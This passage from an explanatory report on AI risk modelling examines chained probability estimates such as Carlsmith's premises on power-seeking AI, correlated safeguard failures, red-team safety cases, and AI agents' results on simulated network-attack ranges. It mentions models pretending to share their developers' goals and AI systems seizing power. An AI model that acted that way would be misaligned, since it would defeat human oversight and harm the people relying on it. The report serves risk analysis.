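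Fischhoff also asked people for the chance that at least one of twelve single spinners would stop in the black. Their average answer was 67%, but combining their own estimates for each spinner gave 99.6%. When people judged the overall chance directly, they overestimated the chance of long chains of events and underestimated the chance that at least one of several alternatives would happen.

A mix of weak and strong targets shifts the true probabilities in those same two directions. A person who guesses the total without multiplying might therefore come closer to the truth than an analyst who multiplies average rates, but only because two errors happen to offset each other. The spinner experiment can't show which estimate to prefer when steps have common causes.

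### Guessing the total or building it up

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong compared estimating a quantity directly with splitting it into parts. To estimate how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year, for example, someone can guess the total, or multiply guesses for the number of adults, the share who smoke and the number each smoker smokes a year. MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed fifteen problems from two earlier studies. Splitting improved accuracy on the nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates worse on the other problems.

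The result looks encouraging for risk models, because a one-in-a-million accident is extreme and uncertain. But the experiments used quantities that somebody could look up afterwards, and people usually know something about the factors behind them, such as roughly how many adults a country has. Few people have a comparable basis for estimating the chance that an AI system that has evaded one safeguard will evade the next.

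For probabilities, the textbook *Uncertain Judgments* cites experiments by Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence that more detailed questions produce better estimates. Kleinmuntz and colleagues studied conditioned assessment, in which a person estimates the chance of an event under each of several conditions and an analyst averages the answers, weighted by how likely each condition is:

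P(E) = P(E | C₁) × P(C₁) + P(E | C₂) × P(C₂) + …

This is a split into cases. Its result is an average, which always lies between the highest and lowest answers, so adding cases can't drive it towards zero the way adding required steps to a chain can. A split into cases also suits a known common cause, such as the difference in staffing between companies.

None of these comparisons tested a rare outcome at the end of a long chain of dependent steps. Fischhoff's spinners had three independent steps and odds as low as one in 500. Scoring people's probabilities also requires outcomes to compare them with, and catastrophes don't provide any. The choice between the two approaches therefore remains open for AI risk. In 2026, a critic of one set of cyber-attack models suggested asking the experts directly for the total.

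### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind about AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position. He divided the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

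| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
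| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Other researchers reviewed the report and gave estimates from less than 0.001% to more than 77%. Splitting the question into premises didn't make them agree, but it helps show where they disagree. A product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them, so a reviewer who uses these premises and ends above 77% must put every premise above 77%, while Carlsmith put four below that. A reviewer could reach about 0.001% by giving each of the six premises a probability of about 15%.

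Most of these premises have no step check in the ordinary sense. An evaluator can test whether a present system seeks power in an artificial setting, but nobody can sample worlds in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and count how many end with humans losing control entirely. The probability given for premise 5 is therefore a person's judgement, and experiments on judgement are almost the only outside evidence of how far to trust it.

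### The multiple-stage objection

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, gave the highest figure of any reviewer. He objected to the form of the argument as well as to the numbers. The institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the alleged mistake in 2016. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. This method gives a low probability to almost any proposition, including ones that turned out to be true.

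Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, while Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied 25%.

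The case is weaker evidence than it looks, and *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast in August might have been reasonable. Changing the combined chance of passing the last two stages from 25% to 75% raises Silver's total only from 1.6% to 4.7%. The prices in March also reflected months of news about how Trump was winning, which a forecaster in August could not have had. Silver still seems wrong to give a candidate who had survived four hard stages no better than an even chance at each of the last two.

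Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method. He had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) an "egregious" example, and Kaufman defended his approach in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had made each probability conditional on nothing having gone wrong earlier, and the chain rule guarantees that multiplying such probabilities gives the correct overall probability if each one is right. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for reasons to say no, and he had set the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

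Kaufman also pointed out that two forecasts, one of them his own, are a small sample. Businesses routinely estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the total, though he gave no figures. The example favours his argument because a business can measure conditional rates, such as the share of customers reaching the checkout who then pay. Carlsmith's premises have no measured rates behind them.

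Part of the objection is that people tend to give middling answers. If they avoid saying 99% for fear of sounding overconfident, multiplying a long list of near-certain steps will make the total much too low. Ten steps with true probabilities of 99% give a total of 90%, but if a cautious forecaster puts each at 90%, the total is 35%. Carlsmith's chain is shorter but still sensitive to small changes. Raising each of his first five premises by 15% of its value (65% becomes 75%, and 40% becomes 46%) doubles the total to 10.3%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% for any of these premises.

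Errors of this kind can also raise the estimated risk. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, put 65% on each, and conclude that the chance of safety is under 8%. Support theory suggests another reason the form of the argument affects the estimate. Six premises that must all hold for a catastrophe are also a list of six ways to avoid one, and spelling out the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability.

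### Poor conditioning and missing routes

Soares and Yudkowsky's case also rests on two points that people often confuse. The first is that forecasters don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. The second is that the listed stages may not all be necessary.

Kaufman accepted the first as a real drawback and a reason to take such predictions less seriously. It is hard to imagine three surprising events and then reason like someone who had lived through them. He had tried to do this in his own model, reasoning that if future technology could scan a frozen brain at all, computers would probably be cheap enough to run the result. He therefore put little weight on cost as an obstacle.

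In Carlsmith's chain, conditioning on the earlier premises is hardest at premise 5, where a reader has to picture a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. That damage might mean that the systems are very hard to control, in which case Carlsmith's 40% for this premise could be too low. Raising it to 65% would make the total 8.3%. The damage might also have warned governments, which then started shutting systems down, and lowering the estimate to 20% would make the total 2.6%. The objection is right that the estimate at this step is fragile, but showing that the true number is higher takes a further argument, because better conditioning can move the answer in either direction.

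A risk tree is faulty if it omits routes to catastrophe, and careful conditioning does not fix this. For example, Carlsmith's premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. His numbers give a 31% chance that the first two premises hold and this one fails. Because his calculation multiplies the premises' probabilities together, it counts no catastrophes in those cases, although a careless developer might release a dangerous system even when a safe one would have been nearly as easy to build. If only 5% of those cases ended in the same catastrophe, the total risk would rise from 5.1% to 6.7%.

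Kaufman replied that he had looked for other routes in the case of cryonics and found none that mattered. The most likely was physical revival of the frozen body, which he gave less than one chance in a thousand. This is the right kind of reply, but it has to be made case by case. For Carlsmith's argument, people would have to estimate, at each premise, how likely the catastrophe is if that premise fails. That requires six more judgements about routes the original list left out, and people may well set these probabilities too low, as the students did with the car.

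## Experiments on whether separate safeguards fail independently

Researchers can measure dependence directly for some kinds of safeguard by building several, giving them all the same inputs, and counting how often they fail together. Software engineers ran such experiments in the 1980s to test N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system uses the majority answer. With three programs, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input, which should be very rare if failures are independent.

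### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 test inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

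The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, where independence would predict less than one, and eight failed together on two inputs.

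Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved more than one program. For example, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. But a shared mistake didn't always lead to joint failures. Four students wrongly assumed they could compare angles by comparing their cosines, and this made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

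Voting still reduced failures a great deal, from an average of about 700 per million inputs for a single program to about 40 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once per million inputs. An engineer who measured each program accurately but assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate more than thirtyfold.

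### The critics and a repeat of the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said the programming process was casual, the programs were small and the 200-input acceptance test was inadequate. They also claimed that their own work had given different results.

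In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed much less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They had kept the acceptance test short so that it would not remove the faults they wanted to study. The UCLA study that supposedly contradicted them had counted identical faults in the code and had not tested whether failures coincided. Such a count could miss coincident failures, since Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same inputs.

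The objection about size is harder to dismiss. The programs were a few hundred lines long and all solved the same problem, and Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other software. The best answer is a repeat of the experiment with other programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied 20 programs that students at four universities had developed by a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, tests on 921,000 inputs again ruled out independence. Knight co-wrote the paper, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics.

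The effect was smaller in the repeat, however. Single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and three-program votes failed on 0.02%. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on at most about 0.01% of inputs. The actual rate was therefore about double the rate expected under independence, or somewhat more, compared with more than thirty times that rate in the original experiment. So even a modeller who knows that safeguards are dependent can't take a correction factor from one system and apply it to another.

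### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an explanation that doesn't require the programmers to communicate or share a teacher. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, defined as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. A typical program's failure rate is the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use.

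Now choose two programmers at random and have them work separately. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the mean of the squared difficulty, which follows the same formula as the two valves with an unknown failure rate:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and one program in ten fails on them, while no program ever fails on the rest. The failure rate of a typical program is

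0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

Assuming independence, two programs would fail together on 0.001², or one input in a million. The true figure is

0.01 × 0.10² = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. Once one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too is 10% instead of 0.1%.

More data would reduce the variance in the valve example, because it came from the analyst's ignorance. Here the variance comes from the task, so an analyst who knows the average failure rate exactly can still get the joint rate wrong. Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs chosen in this way fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Unequal difficulty always makes joint failures more common on average than independence would predict, because a variance is never negative.

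Under the model, adding programs also makes a majority vote less reliable on any input where more than half of all programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails 65% of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100% as the number of programs grows.

Two programs may fail together less often than independence implies if they come from different populations. For instance, one team might have to use a different mathematical method, and the inputs that are hard for one method might be easy for the other. Using separate teams isn't enough to achieve this. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, and suggest that software needs something similar.

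Debugging makes each program in a fault-tolerant system more reliable, but it may also make the programs' remaining faults more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. A safety team that patches two filters against the same list of known attacks could have the same problem, since the attacks that still work against either filter would be the ones missing from that list.

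Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot check independence at very low failure rates. If two safeguards each fail once in a million uses, and fail independently, they will fail together once in a trillion uses. Even showing with 95% confidence that they fail together less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a joint failure.

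### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several programs for one job used to multiply the cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again now that language models write code cheaply. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the benefit depends on whether the same inputs are hard for different models. The same question arises when a developer uses one model to check another's work, or when a risk modeller uses several language models as simulated experts.

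Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

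Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that recorded it. After allowing for these links, Kim and colleagues found that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often on Helm and 5 points more on Hugging Face. Buying models from two companies is therefore a weak guarantee of diversity. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

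These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. A safety filter that only passes or blocks requests can be wrong about a harmful request only by passing it, so any two filters that both miss it agree 100% of the time. Some of the agreement may also be harmless, because when the official answer to a question is mistaken, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

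An older measure called error consistency is closer to what a risk modeller needs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain it and build on it. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Independent models score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. For two safeguards that each fail on a share q of inputs, the definition can be rearranged to give the joint failure rate:

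P(both fail) = q² + k × q × (1 − q)

If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and k is only 0.1, both fail on 0.109% of inputs, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. For the same k, this ratio grows as failures become rarer.

Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of just its top choice. They then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

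A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks is a poor safeguard against them. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern at about the same time, using different data and a different measure. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and neither tested models released in 2026.

In one test, Kim and colleagues also counted joint outcomes directly. They had 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Part of the difference is legitimate, because an applicant who suits none of the jobs should be rejected everywhere. But multiplying the 20 firms' rejection rates would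 underestimate the share of applicants with no interviews by a factor of about 60, even though each rate is correct.

### A safety case built from separate tests

To show that their safeguards work, developers have to combine test results. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), working with the UK's AI Security Institute, set out one way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks and account bans. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, so the developer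 tests some components separately and combines the results.

The developer pays a red team to try to get harmful requests answered despite the safeguards, and records how long each request takes them. The main evaluation covers every safeguard except bans. Testers who do something that would get them banned carry on, but the developer adds time to their score. A separate team determines how much to add by measuring how long a banned user would need to regain access.

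An uplift model then converts the times into an estimate of risk, using much the same formula as Murray and colleagues. The chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps trying, and safeguards make each stage take longer. If a novice would need 30 days with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add 60, only attackers willing to work for 90 days make the same progress.

This design avoids part of the problem with step checks. The main evaluation runs refusal training and the classifiers together, so the red team's times already reflect any weakness they share, and nobody has to multiply their separate failure rates.

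Adding the time for bans is harder to justify. Averages add even when the delays are correlated, so the average total delay will be right if both measurements are. But the risk comes mostly from attackers who get through before they give up. Suppose the main safeguards delay an attacker by either 10 or 50 days, with equal odds, and bans do the same. The average total is 60 days. If attackers give up after 30 days, a quarter of them get through when the two delays are independent, but half do when the same attackers are quick at both. Since different teams measure the two delays, the developer can't tell from the results which case applies, but could find out by testing some people on both. Clymer and colleagues instead rely on caution, and want red team members to be more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for.

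Clymer and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent of the others. They say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Attempts would no longer be independent if somebody published a method that defeats the safeguards on every request, because all the attackers would benefit at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate this common cause. In their example, the safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit, while the developer has promised to respond within one month. The three months come from illustrative inputs, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the plan wouldn't work for harms that an attacker can cause in a few days. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

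### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

There are no joint failures to count yet for techniques meant to keep future, more capable systems from causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) therefore compares the conditions under which each technique might fail.

Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven conditions. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are exposed to the same five conditions:

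- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Six of the seven techniques are exposed to the last of these. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing its own goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a reason not to use it.

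They also see promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, nearly every condition that could undermine one of these methods would not affect the other. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai call this argument exploratory, and it is based on mechanisms rather than measurements. Some entries in their list are debatable. For example, their summary table shows iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and with collusion between AI systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A modeller also can't infer from a shared condition how often two techniques would fail together. The four students who made the same mistake about cosines seldom had their programs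 fail on the same input. Modellers can use the list to identify candidate common causes for a fault tree, much as nuclear engineers look for shared causes before they estimate from plant records how often those causes occur.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose the main safeguard fails 1% of the time. If a backup also fails 1% of the time, but always in the same cases, the risk stays at 1%. A backup that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the main safeguard, cuts the risk to 0.2%.

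## Tests of AI systems on single steps and on whole tasks

A few recent tests of AI systems recorded how often each step succeeded and how often the whole task did. An analyst can multiply the success rates of the steps and compare the product with the success rate of the whole task.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. In one group, 76 participants could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety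 classifiers switched off.

The trial's main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The fourth row of the table is the product of the three rows above it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
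| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| All three, if independent | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
| All three, as recorded | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Nine people finished, but only two or three would have been expected to if success at each task were independent of success at the others. Part of the gap comes from the study's design. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, which lowered their chances at every task. Allowing for both raises the expected number to between four and five.

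General ability or persistence probably explains much of the rest. Participants received ready-made DNA for the virus task, so failing at cloning could not stop them from producing virus. Yet five of the nine people in the internet group who produced virus (56%) had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 18% of the whole group. Statistical models that gave each participant a general level of skill also predicted the results much better than models that did not. Skill is therefore a common cause, much like the weak and strong targets in the earlier example.

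### Why the uplift per task doesn't multiply

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under their model, which includes each person's skill, the uplift for the core sequence of three tasks is only 1.32. Cubing the single-task estimate would instead give 2.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 18.

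This is because the same people tend to succeed at several tasks. Suppose 10% of novices can do all three tasks, everybody else fails all three, and AI raises that share to 14%. The success rates on each task and on the whole sequence all rise by a factor of 1.4. If the tasks were independent, the same three improvements would raise the rate for the sequence by a factor of 2.7.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the counts are cumulative. More people in the AI group started the tasks, and anyone who never started a task is missing from every later step. Still, the statistical analysis of how far people got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

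The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped people finish. With so few finishers, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the recorded ratio is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The lack of a significant difference is therefore a poor reason to set the uplift to zero in a risk model.

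### A step-by-step forecast that reality could test

Hong and colleagues used a small step-by-step model to forecast completion rates and decide how many people to recruit. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production without AI, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% with it. They also assumed a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production. The model predicted that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The first prediction was nearly three times the actual rate, and the second was nearly eight times.

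Without AI, the estimate for cell culture was about right, but those for cloning and virus production were each more than three times too high. Multiplied together, these errors would have made the total about 11 times too high. It was only three times too high because the tasks were more closely linked than in the model, which raised the true completion rate. An analyst who saw only the total would have underestimated the errors in the steps.

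A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which were also too high but closer than the planners' numbers. One trial can't show that forecasting the total works better in general, and the planners chose their numbers to set a sample size. But both groups expected far more help from AI than the trial found.

The result also comes from mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours of training in AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for the most capable systems. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Even its whole-chain result therefore covers only part of the chain a real attacker would face.

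### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether an AI system can carry out a long attack by itself. According to AISI, the network has four subnets and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The attack is a sequence of 32 steps that starts just after the attacker has got in and ends with control of the whole network. A run's score is the number of steps completed within a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

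AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 for two Anthropic models, each run ten times. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three times, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished.

The simplest model of such a chain gives every step the same chance of success, p, whatever happened earlier, and ends the run at the first failure. The chance of completing at least k steps is then pᵏ. Adding these chances for all 32 steps gives the average number completed:

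average steps = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

Under the equal-step model, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a p of about 0.953. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.953³², or 0.21, so about two of its ten runs should have finished. None did, which would happen by chance about one time in eleven. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies a p of 0.976 and a finish rate of 46%, compared with the recorded 30%. Ten runs are too few to reject the equal-step model in either case, but both AI systems finished less often than it predicts.

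The unfinished runs also got further than the equal-step model predicts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, compared with a prediction of about 12, and Mythos Preview averaged about 18, compared with about 13. One possible explanation is that the hardest steps come in the middle of the attack or later, so many runs get stuck there.

The token budget is another common cause. If a model needs six million tokens per step, a budget of 100 million covers only 16 steps, and the model never finishes the task. If it needs three million, it always finishes. Real runs vary more than this, but a run that stops because it runs out of tokens has not failed at any step. AISI found that models were still making progress as their budgets grew, so the number of steps completed depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows.

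Models that average 16 steps can finish at very different rates. If every run stops at step 16, the finish rate is zero. If half of the runs finish and half fail immediately, the average is still 16, but the finish rate is 50%. A modeller estimating the chance of a complete attack should use the number of runs that finish.

### Small gains per step, large gains overall

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six runs out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. In the equal-step model, doubling the finish rate from 30% to 60% takes only a small improvement at each step:

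0.963³² = 0.30 and 0.984³² = 0.60

A tester would need about 900 attempts per model at a single step to reliably detect the difference between 0.963 and 0.984, but only about 40 runs of the whole chain per model to tell 30% from 60%. With only ten runs per model, the gap between three completed runs and six could easily be due to chance.

AISI's tests of separate skills fit this pattern. According to the trade publication UC Today, the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed just over 85% of apprentice-level tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. But it was clearly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the 32-step attack. Easy tasks may distinguish poorly between strong models, and AISI's harder tasks may do better. But a risk modeller who relied on the apprentice-level scores would have had little reason to treat the models differently.

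The equal-step model fails badly when an analyst applies it from one attack to another. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* says the range has seven steps. At a success rate of 0.984 per step, the newer Mythos Preview should have finished 89% of its runs there. It finished three out of ten, which implies a rate of only 0.84 per step. The designers of each range decide what counts as a step, so a per-step success rate from one range can't simply be used in a model of a different attack.

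Tests on other cyber ranges have shown similar weaknesses. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark with several networks, reports that AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but that results varied widely between runs and the systems had difficulty with long chains of actions after the first break-in.

The Last Ones is also an easier target than most companies, because it has no active defenders and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Every run attacks the same network, so the finish rate can't reveal hidden common causes that make some companies weak at every step. The rate measures how often a model beats this network, and a modeller still has to estimate how many real networks resemble it.

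### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The research non-profit METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts, instead of by its number of steps. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, that experts have completed or whose length experts have estimated. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it.

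In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time. This is the equal-step model with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks should complete a quarter of the eight-hour ones. The formula also predicts the 80% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five:

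80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

The fit is worse for later models. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the estimates were 3 hours 6 minutes and at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most 0.19. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has also added tasks and corrected a statistical mistake, so figures from different dates are not strictly comparable.

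In METR's data, a model's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is normally much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure grow by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles. With the average slope in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that factor is about 1.8, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

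Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after another researcher reanalysed METR's data. The new analysis used a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every model and usually near 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this disproved a constant rate. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose k was similar to that of other models even though its 50% and 80% horizons were unusually far apart.

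### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling failure rate might mean that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task. It might also mean that METR's tasks differ in difficulty in ways their length doesn't capture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so some of the consistent results may be less certain than they look. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about half the time. Even so, tasks of similar length clearly differ a great deal in difficulty.

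Such a mixture can produce METR's pattern even if the failure rate on each kind of task is constant. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 20 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is then about two hours and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. As with the weak and strong targets, the failures on the hard cases mostly happen early.

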